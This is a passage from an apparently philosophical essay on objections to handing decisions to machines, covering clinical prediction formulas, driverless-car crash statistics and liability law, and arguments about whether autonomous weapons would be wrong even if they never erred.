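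The studies therefore show that clinicians overrule formulas too freely, but leave open whether they should ever do it. Grove and Meehl suggest setting a high threshold for overruling a formula, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea. A broken leg meets the threshold because the cast is visible and its effect on a person's plans is well known, while an impression such as "He seems to have turned a corner" does not. The objection would not apply to a system that never erred, since it would already have taken the cast into account.

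### Uniqueness and dignity

The claim that each person is unique combines two objections. One, about accuracy, is that statistics on other people can't tell us what this person will do. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds and how often patients die from it. Her doctor replies that she is unique and shouldn't want to be a mere statistic. She would be right to be annoyed, because the doctor doesn't know whether she will survive and the percentages are the best guide available.

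They concede one real difficulty, that everyone belongs to many groups at once. Meehl's own estimated chance of dying within a year started at the figure for a white man of 75, rose when his damaged heart valve was included, and fell when his habit of walking five miles a day was added. Narrower groups fit the person better but contain fewer cases, so the percentages become less reliable. More data eases this problem, so this too is an in-practice objection.

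The other objection would apply even if predictions were perfect. A prisoner may feel that a parole board should judge him on what he has done and who he has become, not on how similar men behaved. The surgery example doesn't answer this objection, because the patient asks for the statistics to make her own choice, whereas the board uses statistics to make a choice about the prisoner. Basing the formula on facts about his own conduct can address part of the complaint, but even a flawless forecast of his behaviour would treat him as something to forecast. Courts that use risk scores now hear the same complaint, and many patients think that medical AI neglects what is unique about them.

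Clinicians also objected that *formulas are dehumanizing* because they treat the patient as an object like "a white rat or a coin being flipped". Grove and Meehl reply that deciding and talking are separate activities, so a doctor who picks penicillin because trials favour it can still be kind when she explains the choice. They also argue that caring for someone means wanting what is good for her, and that a clinician who uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient for the sake of his own feelings.

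The second reply works against a clinician who is protecting his own comfort, but not against a patient who wants a person to decide, knows that the formula is more accurate, and accepts the extra risk, because nobody is using her for anything. Such a preference carries less weight in a parole hearing or a decision about a violent patient, where a mistake can harm other people.

Dawes met a milder form of the objection at a Renaissance fair, where he overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on the basis of mere numbers, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. Dawes answers that they can't, and that an interview wouldn't have told them either. Her grades summed up more than three years of work, which is better evidence than half an hour of conversation. This is a good answer if she worried that the department had misjudged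 her, but not if she thought that somebody ought to have met her before turning her down, which is an in-principle objection. The research is still relevant to that objection, because it shows how much worse decisions would be if the meeting influenced them. Objectors can still decide that meeting applicants is worth some worse decisions, but they can no longer deny the trade-off.

### Why so few people used the formulas

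In 1979 Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to select applicants, and even these used it only to screen out the weakest before people made the final choice. In 1996 Grove and Meehl wrote that most professionals still relied on their own judgement. Many told them that the dispute was needless because they used both methods. But if a committee wants to reject a student whom the formula would admit, one of them has to prevail, and in practice it was the committee.

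Some people objected that formulas were inaccurate, without claiming that human judgement was more accurate. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better. A formula's worst mistakes are easy to notice because any competent person would have avoided them, while a clinician's mistakes look reasonable at the time and may never be discovered. One dean dismissed a formula whose predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with later performance, compared with 0.2 for the committee's, saying that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes suspects that people like the dean assume the future must be predictable, so they think that if a formula predicts it badly, something better must exist.

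Grove and Meehl propose six causes of the resistance, including fear of losing work, damage to professional pride, attachment to theories, and a general dislike of seeing computers beat people. They think the biggest cause is poor scientific education, and say that many practitioners had never heard of the research. They offer no survey of clinicians as evidence and were hardly neutral, so their explanation is best treated as informed guesswork. Unlike the 17 objections, their list includes self-interest. If most of the social workers who write reports for a court learned that a formula could replace them, several might tell the judge that every defendant is unique rather than admit they feared for their jobs.

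Dawes noticed that when one objection failed, people often moved to another, such as that the study used the wrong judges, measured the wrong outcome or covered too short a period. He calls this arguing from a vacuum, because the critics appealed to evidence that nobody had collected, though they had had 25 years to collect it. A person whose reasons keep changing while her conclusion stays the same probably has some other reason. It might be self-interest, or an in-principle objection that she doesn't expect her colleagues to respect because they like to present their profession as scientific. New accuracy data won't change her mind in either case. We can't tell from the record which reason she has, and it would be a mistake to assume it is self-interest.

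Other people did change their minds. Robert Holt, a psychologist who had criticized Meehl for decades, wrote in 1986 that clinicians who believe they can predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer are foolish and at times unethical. In 1970 Dawes proposed a points system for sharing out cuts to student fellowships at the University of Oregon, and was told that human judgement can't be systematized. Six months later a university committee adopted such a system. No new study of accuracy had appeared, but the members had realized that they couldn't defend cuts based on intuition to the departments that lost out. Institutional demands of this kind usually count against machines.

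### Aims other than accuracy

Holt's concession was limited. He had long suggested that prediction might not be a very important part of what clinicians do, and some clinicians said their goal was to understand patients. Grove and Meehl call this argument immoral, because taxpayers and patients are paying for good decisions, not for a clinician's intellectual satisfaction. Their criticism is fair when the task is to decide whom to release or admit, but not when it is applied to therapy, where a patient may come partly to be understood.

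Meehl had granted much of this himself. In his address *Wanted—a Good Cookbook* (1956), he said that a therapist has certain powers that are practically impossible to duplicate, because the therapist is the same kind of organism as the client. Weizenbaum later based his case against computer psychiatrists on a similar idea. But Meehl thought straight prediction was a poor use of those powers. He would have had therapists continue to treat clients and left the forecasts to a clerk. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further and say that experts should sometimes hand their caseload to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

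But handing a caseload to a formula also requires someone to choose what the formula should predict. A university that admits students using a formula that predicts professors' ratings assumes that it should want students whom professors rate highly. None of the 136 studies could test such choices, because each took the outcome as given and compared only how well people and formulas predicted it.

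Dawes describes a case in which researchers separated value judgements from factual ones. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had the experts rate each bullet on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each factor mattered, so the researchers used a formula that weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power than the old one and less risk of injury, and the city council accepted it.

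The new bullet was better than the old one on every count, so that comparison didn't depend on the weights. The weights did matter for choosing among the eight bullets that no rival beat on both stopping power and harm. Among those eight, more stopping power meant more harm, and the equal weights determined how much extra harm to accept, though nobody had argued that equal weights were right.

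## Driverless cars

The formulas that Meehl and Dawes studied only made predictions, and a clinician could overrule them. A driverless car brakes or swerves before anyone can approve its choice, so its passengers have fully delegated decisions that can kill. Yet most objections to driverless cars in the 2010s were about how well they would perform.

Critics had five main worries. The cars would crash, and nobody could show that they were safe before allowing them on the road. The cars might have to choose whom to hit, and nobody would be to blame when one killed someone. Drivers would also no longer control their own cars.

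Two crashes illustrate the first worry. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger write in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that these two crashes were enough to shut down the companies' programmes.

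### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Fatal crashes are so rare that a clean record over a few million miles proves little. Suppose a car is in fatal crashes at a rate of r per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a car this dangerous would have only a 5% chance of getting so far without a death. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is about 3. So after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

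r ≈ 3/n

A fleet with 30 million clean miles could therefore still be killing 10 people per 100 million miles, about nine times the American average.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this rule in *Driving to safety*. The human rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is roughly 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. The most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million miles.

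Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer if the difference is modest. If a fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, we would expect about 44 deaths over 5 billion miles instead of 55. That gap is only just big enough to rule out luck. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before companies released them.

This is a verification objection, and it seemed at first that only widespread use could supply the evidence people wanted before allowing it. But injuries are far more common than deaths. At 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the same rule requires only about 4 million miles. Companies could also start with a few cars in a few places and expand as the evidence came in. Driving also has an advantage over lending and parole, because the operator finds out about a crash whatever the car decided.

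Waiting for certainty can itself cause harm, as RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argued. RAND's researchers modelled releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers, and found that this prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But the model assumes that the early cars are slightly safer, which nobody could yet show, so it doesn't answer the verification objection.

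By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It adds more than 4 million miles a week, so it passed 275 million in early July. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) puts the American death rate in 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate the rule requires 250 million miles, slightly less than the earlier target.

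Waymo has still not passed the test, because its miles have not been free of deaths. The website Humanoid Liability reports that a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 involved an empty Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Although blaming the Waymo for the Dallas death would be strange, leaving such deaths out for Waymo alone would make the comparison unfair, because the human death rate includes crashes that the other driver caused.

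Once there has been a death, we have to compare counts. On ordinary streets in Waymo's areas, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, based on figures that Teoh and colleagues collected. (This is higher than 1.20 partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car.) At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. By chance, they would be in one or none about 2% of the time, and two or fewer about 6% of the time. So one fatal crash would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, and two would fall just short. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately, and counts them together with serious injuries.

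### What the crash records show

The best independent comparison comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. They studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Their main problem was that companies had to report even a light bump to the federal government, while ordinary drivers often tell nobody. The researchers therefore read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 22% in which a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos. They left out freeways, where the driverless cars did not yet go.

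| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| Ran into the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| Another car ran into it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
| T-bone or angled | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower (41% to 74% lower) |
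| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89% lower) |

The cyclist row is very weak evidence, since one crash more or less would change it completely. Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million miles, over which its cars were in 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where the company calculates that human drivers would have been in 65. For pedestrians the figures are 7 and 93, and for crashes between cars at intersections, 15 and 404. Waymo's cars were in 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, against an expected 58 for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small number, the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

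Waymo's employees have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Driverless cars do best where their own driving matters most, and worst where someone else runs into them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) finds the same pattern across all the American companies that have to report. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they ran into the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two were equally common.

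Some of the improvement in injuries has nothing to do with driving. About half the Waymos in the insurers' study were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars can't explain the whole improvement, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. Waymo also adjusts the injury-crash figures for human drivers upwards because people fail to report about 32% of these crashes. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

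A sceptic can also object that the companies supply much of the evidence. Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, and the insurers' researchers had to use its figures. Companies also write the crash descriptions, which Jang analysed with a language model. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the driverless car had done the hitting, but the model identified this from the descriptions in only 7. Good results for Waymo are no evidence about a competitor that keeps its mileage secret, so the verification objection still applies to the rest of the industry.

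It also matters which drivers we compare the cars with. The human average includes people who are drunk, texting or racing, and as Teoh and colleagues point out, beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A passenger who would otherwise take a taxi might care more about how the cars compare with taxi drivers. Waymo says no public data exist for a thorough comparison of that kind. The group Impact NYC attempted one for New York and concluded that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire drivers but a higher rate of serious ones. The newsletter writer Andrew Miller says the claim is wrong. The ordinary average is the right comparison for estimating the effect on road deaths, because it includes the dangerous drivers who are on the road.

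### Mistakes that crash rates miss

In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Officials said three of the cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet, though another report gave 3,871. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

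The crash comparisons cover only ordinary streets, so no one could have predicted this problem from them. Relying on them for other conditions is the same mistake as trusting a bank's system to decide on mortgages because it did well on small loans.

School buses are a more worrying case. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 after its cars drove past stopped buses that had their red lights flashing. In November 2026 the federal safety regulator began investigating whether the change had worked, and said that most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. But passing a stopped school bus usually harms nobody, so a regulator who waited for crash figures would learn of the problem only after a child had been hit.

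These objections are about errors, and better software can answer them. They also show that a machine's errors can be more widespread than a person's. One driver ignoring a school bus doesn't make other drivers do it, but cars that share one program may all have the same fault, and a bad update could give them all a new one overnight. A good update can also correct every car overnight, much faster than human drivers could be retrained.

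### Who answers for a crash

Traffic law assumes that someone is driving. If a car drives itself through a red light while its owner reads a newspaper, punishing the owner seems unfair, and a court can't punish the car. Safer software makes such violations less frequent but doesn't settle who should be held responsible for them. The objection is therefore institutional, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shows how a legislature can address it.

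Under the Act, a car can count as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", and can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives itself. She still has to insure the car, stay fit to drive, and take over if the car gives her proper warning. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee it. The car has to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. If it drives badly, regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw its authorization.

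Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays victims without waiting for anyone to settle the blame, and can then try to recover the money from whoever is liable.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold information regulators need. A law that makes the company responsible is of little use if only the company knows what happened. Cruise, for example, later admitted filing a false report about the 2023 crash, leaving out the dragging.

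Britain has worked out who pays and whom regulators can punish, though in 2025 the government did not expect the whole system to be running before late 2027. A bereaved family may still feel that a fine does not make up for having no driver to hold guilty. Philosophers call the problem of whether anyone deserves blame in such a case the responsibility gap, and it matters more for weapons than for cars.

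### Choosing whom to hit

The most famous objection of the 2010s came from a thought experiment in which a car can't stop in time and must either hit several pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million answers to dilemmas like this from people around the world. Most people wanted to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between countries. Two years earlier, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but would rather ride in one that wouldn't.

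Real crashes have looked very different from this puzzle. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the insurers' study, the Waymo was standing still in 28, so it had no choice about whom to hit, and was going no faster than 10 miles per hour in another 12. The puzzle also requires the car to have time to identify and compare its possible victims but not to brake, which is unlikely. A German government ethics commission said in 2017 that nobody could write a standard rule for true dilemmas, and that cars must never choose victims by personal features such as age or sex.

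A milder version of the dilemma comes up every day, however. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave her more room by moving closer to oncoming traffic, which makes her safer and the car's passenger less safe. No single pass looks like a choice about who should die, but over a billion passes, the amount of room cars are set to leave affects who gets hurt. Even a perfect driver needs such a setting, so making the cars more accurate can't answer this objection. People can answer it by choosing the priority in public and checking that the cars follow it, which the weaker version of Moor's limit also requires.

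Some people will still feel that a machine should never apply a rule about whose life to risk, but I find this hard to accept for cars. A human driver in an emergency swerves by reflex, without weighing anyone's life. Keeping machines out of it would protect that reflex rather than a moral judgement. Weapons may be different, since they are meant to kill.

### The freedom to drive

The worry about losing control also has several parts. Someone may want a steering wheel because she doesn't trust the software, and a good enough safety record would resolve that objection. Moor made this point with imaginary cars that were safer when nobody could override them. Someone else may worry about losing her skill. As long as she sometimes has to take over, this objection gets stronger as the car improves. A British user-in-charge who takes over twice a year will probably do it badly, and with a better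 car she would get even less practice. If she never has to take over, her loss of skill is no longer dangerous, but it is still a loss if she was proud of driving well.

Others think that people should be free to drive because they value doing the driving themselves. This objection would remain however safe driverless cars became. It applies to making driverless cars compulsory, but not to robotaxis that people can choose whether to take. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard proposed something close to compulsion in 2017, arguing that once driverless cars are safer than people, it will be wrong to let people drive.

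This objection passes all three sorting questions, so it is in-principle, and better cars make it more pressing because they strengthen the case for a ban on human driving. But other reasons can outweigh it. Unlike a climber, who mostly risks her own life, a driver also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it. If every car could match the Waymo rate in the insurers' study, each million miles that people chose to drive themselves would bring nearly three extra crashes. I think that would eventually justify banning human drivers from crowded city centres. It would be a much weaker reason to ban them from empty country roads.

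## Autonomous weapons: would a perfect machine still be wrong?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Unlike a driverless car, which kills only when something goes wrong, it kills when it works as intended. Many people think using such a weapon is wrong however well it works, and governments have spent years discussing a ban.

To test that view, imagine a weapon that never makes an unlawful strike. It never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, never fires on anyone who has surrendered, and never attacks a military target when doing so would kill more civilians than the laws of war allow. Everyone knows this. Any objection that still applies does not depend on the weapon making mistakes.

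### The practical problems

Real weapons are not perfect machines. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, describes how much a weapon would have to understand to identify legitimate targets. In some places civilians carry rifles as a matter of male honour. Children may be climbing on an old tank in a playground. An unconscious soldier can look just like one lying in ambush. The weapon would also have to judge proportionality by weighing expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of an attack, other ways of gaining that advantage, and the consequences of waiting. In 2016 Sparrow could not imagine a computer doing this without human-level intelligence. But he thought the problems were much smaller under the sea, in the air and in tank battles, where there are few civilians.

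Proportionality is a fuzzy standard in Moor's sense, because experts disagree about how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge or a radar station would justify. So there isn't always a single correct answer for the imaginary weapon to give. At best, its answers always fall within the range that reasonable experts would accept.

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task when particular people use it. A rifle that works in a laboratory may jam in a desert, and a trained marine will keep the sand out of it better than a novice. Some missiles predictably home in on the strongest radio signal ahead of them. If someone fires one where that signal comes from a civilian transmitter, the missile will hit it, and Wood blames the user. So even a perfect weapon needs commanders who send it only where it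 works reliably. The philosopher Burri, quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, draws the encouraging conclusion from a similar point that the machine doesn't need sophisticated moral reasoning if a conscientious officer chooses where it operates.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did that would face trial. Sparrow argues that here there would be nobody to try:

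1. It is wrong to wage war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to learn and to act in ways they can't predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because she doesn't control which targets it chooses.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer.
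5. There is no other plausible candidate, so it is wrong to wage war with such weapons.

Some object to autonomous weapons because no one could be held responsible for the crimes they commit. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that this objection loses its force if the weapon never makes a mistake. If it could not commit a crime, no one would need to stand trial.

The first premise also covers lawful deaths, though. A dead soldier's widow may want to know who killed her husband and why. The commander who sent the weapon can partly answer her by explaining that it was sent to stop his unit from crossing a river. The commander may be unable to say why it picked him and not the man beside him, but neither could an artillery officer. The widow has a complaint about the machine in particular only if there is some reason why a person must choose each target.

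Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that the responsibility gap exists even for weapons that make mistakes. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently to be mere tools but understand too little to take the blame. Simpson and Müller point out that we can easily find someone to blame when children kill in war. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for what they did. It is negligent to give a deadly task to a person or machine that isn't competent to do it.

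They do accept a smaller gap. Suppose engineers build a bridge to the proper standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, killing people. Nobody is to blame for the deaths, because nobody had a duty to make the bridge stronger. If it could be right to use a weapon that mistakenly attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame for those mistakes either.

They argue that whether this could be right depends on whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. They don't think counting the dead is enough, and they explain why with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, and a government can choose among several policies.

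| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but only by raising the risk to a million people fivefold. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. An army that sends robots does something similar to G. Its own soldiers face no risk, and civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from a human army. Policy H would be fairer, but no weapon makes it possible. Simpson and Müller therefore allow autonomous weapons provided the risk to civilians is both lower than with an all-human army and as low as technology can feasibly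 make it.

Sparrow rejects the related argument that civilians would consent to the robots. People who say they would rather face a machine than a poorly trained 19-year-old with a rifle are choosing between two threats, which doesn't really amount to consent. But Simpson and Müller's argument depends on each civilian having a good reason to prefer the machine, not on actual consent.

Some people may have no such reason even when the average risk falls. Suppose that in a district of 10,000 civilians, a human army would wrongly kill 1 in 1,000, or 10 people. A machine would wrongly kill only 6, but 5 of them would be among the 500 men who carry rifles by custom. Those men's risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. This is policy F, which Simpson and Müller's reasoning should forbid even though the machine kills fewer people overall.

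The perfect weapon passes their test easily because it never kills anyone unlawfully, though it may still kill civilians near a lawful target, as lawful bombing does. The remaining responsibility gap is mostly institutional. A law could make commanders or manufacturers answer for whatever a weapon does, much as Britain has done for self-driving cars.

### Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

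Purves and colleagues make two arguments of their own. The first is about moral judgement:

1. A weapon could exercise moral judgement only if someone could write that judgement down as rules.
2. Nobody can write moral judgement down as rules.
3. So no weapon can exercise moral judgement.

Many philosophers accept something like the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully we draw up a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. "Never fire on an ambulance" needs an exception for an ambulance carrying rockets to the front. That exception needs its own exception if there are patients on board, and perhaps a further one if the rockets are about to hit a crowded station.

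Machine learning is a problem for the first premise. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* says such arguments rest on an outdated picture of AI, in which a programmer writes every instruction. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, learned patterns that nobody had written down for it. The essay suggests training a weapon in a similar way, on battlefield recordings and simulations in which people have graded the possible actions as morally better or worse.

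A defender could answer that a trained network is still a set of rules, since it is a fixed calculation with billions of numbers in it. But McDowell was writing about rules that people could state and follow, which leaves open whether some calculation could match a wise person's judgement. So the argument uses "rules" in two senses. The first premise is false if rules are what a programmer could write down, and nobody has established the second if any calculation counts as a set of rules.

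However, people can read a list of rules and look for mistakes, but they can't do that with the billions of numbers a machine learns from examples. The people who graded the examples may also have disagreed or shared a blind spot. These are good reasons to distrust a real weapon, but they are verification objections.

The argument about rules would not count against the perfect weapon even if it were sound. Its conclusion is that machines will always get some moral questions wrong, and the imaginary weapon gets none wrong. Purves and colleagues call the argument "non-contingent" because, if it is right, it applies to every machine anyone could build. But it is still an objection about errors, namely that they can never be eliminated.

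They also concede that a machine without moral judgement might make fewer mistakes overall. A soldier can make an empirical mistake, such as taking a camera for a gun. He can also make a practical mistake, such as firing a moment too late and hitting a bystander, or a moral mistake, where he knows all the facts but weighs them badly. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks human soldiers make 12 empirical, 6 practical and 2 moral mistakes, and a machine makes 3, 1 and 6. The machine makes three times as many moral mistakes but half as many in total. Anyone who still prefers the soldiers has to explain why it is worse to die from a moral mistake than from an empirical or practical one.

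### Acting for the right reasons

Their second argument still applies to the perfect weapon:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons, for example because the target threatens innocent people.
2. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, or at least an awareness that something counts as a reason.
3. Machines have none of these.
4. So an autonomous weapon never kills for the right reasons, even when it kills the right people.

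Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. The first is a racist who has always longed to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mostly by that group invades his own, he enlists and gets to kill them. The second is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting people but never sees the harm as a reason not to do it. Both men fight in a just war and obey its rules to the letter. Purves and colleagues argue that if it still seems wrong to send them, then obeying the rules is not all that matters, and the machine is like the sociopath.

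The racist is a poor comparison, because he acts for a bad reason and the machine acts for none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to argue for autonomous weapons. It holds that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is better than soldiers who will only probably act for the right one. Purves and Jenkins later conceded, in a paper with Michael Skerker, that their argument can support autonomous weapons as well as oppose them.

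The sociopath is a closer match. But part of our unease about him may come from worry about what he will do when nobody is watching, or after the war, even though in the example he follows the rules. Another part may come from a sense that he lacks something every person ought to have. That wouldn't apply to a machine, which is no more a defective person than a torpedo is.

Armies already contain some sociopaths, because it is hard to screen them all out. Purves and colleagues reply that failing to exclude a few is very different from deciding to deploy large numbers of them. This reply is fair, but it works only if the machine is like the sociopath.

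Someone other than the machine may be acting for the right reasons. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that the chain of command puts moral responsibility on officers, so it may be enough for them to give their orders with the right intention. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon to stop an invasion has an excellent reason for doing so. Purves and colleagues would answer that she never decided to kill the particular man it kills. As with the widow's question, the dispute is about whether someone has to decide on each death separately.

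Purves and colleagues use a landmine to show how other reasons could outweigh this objection without removing it. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A smart mine that recognized soldiers would be choosing whom to kill, and doing so without the right reasons, so they accept an objection to it that doesn't apply to the ordinary mine. But the smart mine would spare children, which counts in its favor.

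They don't say how bad it is in itself to let a machine choose (c in the first section's model), but their example suggests that c is not very large. If ordinary mines would kill 30 villagers and smart ones none, it would be very hard to justify laying the ordinary ones just to keep a machine from choosing who dies.

### Respect for the person killed

In his 2016 paper, Sparrow looks for the problem in the relationship between the killer and the person killed. He builds on a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we do to someone intentionally, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject". Shooting a soldier because he is attacking you can meet this standard, since it responds to what he is doing and he could understand why you did it. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

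1. Killing in war is compatible with respect only if the killer acknowledges the other person's humanity, including whatever makes him a legitimate target.
2. When an autonomous weapon picks a target, no person decides whether he should live or die.
3. The weapon can't acknowledge anyone's humanity.
4. So the killing is disrespectful, even if the target is lawful.

Sparrow himself has doubts about the second premise. Perhaps an officer does the killing and the robot is only the means. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there. When soldiers lay a mine, it isn't even settled yet whom it will kill. If these officers and soldiers can still respect the people they kill, it is hard to see why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can't. Jenkins and Purves press this point in *Robots and Respect* (2016) and call the supposed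 difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

The comparison might instead make us think less of the older weapons. Many people are uneasy about landmines, and most countries have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. But anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on this ground would also have to reject cruise missiles and most artillery.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest another reading of Nagel, in which he cared mainly about why the victim becomes a target. It is disrespectful to kill someone for his ethnicity or for being in the wrong place, but not for taking up arms. On this reading, using a perfect autonomous weapon would be more respectful than firing a shell, because the weapon would attack people only for what they were doing, while a shell hits whoever happens to be there.

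Sparrow therefore falls back on a weaker argument, that sending a robot to kill people expresses contempt for them because that is how people understand it. He cites a survey that found widespread hostility to the idea, and says that using such weapons treats enemies "like vermin". He admits that this disrespect is partly a matter of convention, but thinks it still matters. Mutilating a dead soldier is a war crime because of the contempt it shows, even though it causes him no pain and what counts as mutilation varies between societies. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* likewise says that the worry is about the respect moral agents owe each other, not about death by robot being more horrible.

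But Simpson and Müller expect this convention to change, as others have. People were reluctant to use self-checkout machines in supermarkets but soon got used to them, and nobody now thinks artillery is more disrespectful than hand-to-hand fighting. Simpson and Müller argue that as robots take over more ordinary tasks, sending one will stop being an insult.

They may be right, but people don't get used to every weapon. Sparrow notes that chemical weapons were once accepted and are now forbidden. Skerker and his co-authors reply that poison gas causes needless suffering and that an autonomous weapon doesn't have to. A soldier hit by a missile suffers the same injuries whether a person or a program chose him as the target.

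The conventional argument does not depend on the weapon making mistakes, and a new law could not directly remove it, because a parliament can't vote to change what an act expresses. But the argument would no longer hold if attitudes changed. Campaigners therefore have a reason to hurry, since people could lose their revulsion as they get used to these weapons. A treaty signed now might preserve that revulsion, and people would later see the treaty as having recognized something that was wrong all along.

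### What soldiers permit each other to do

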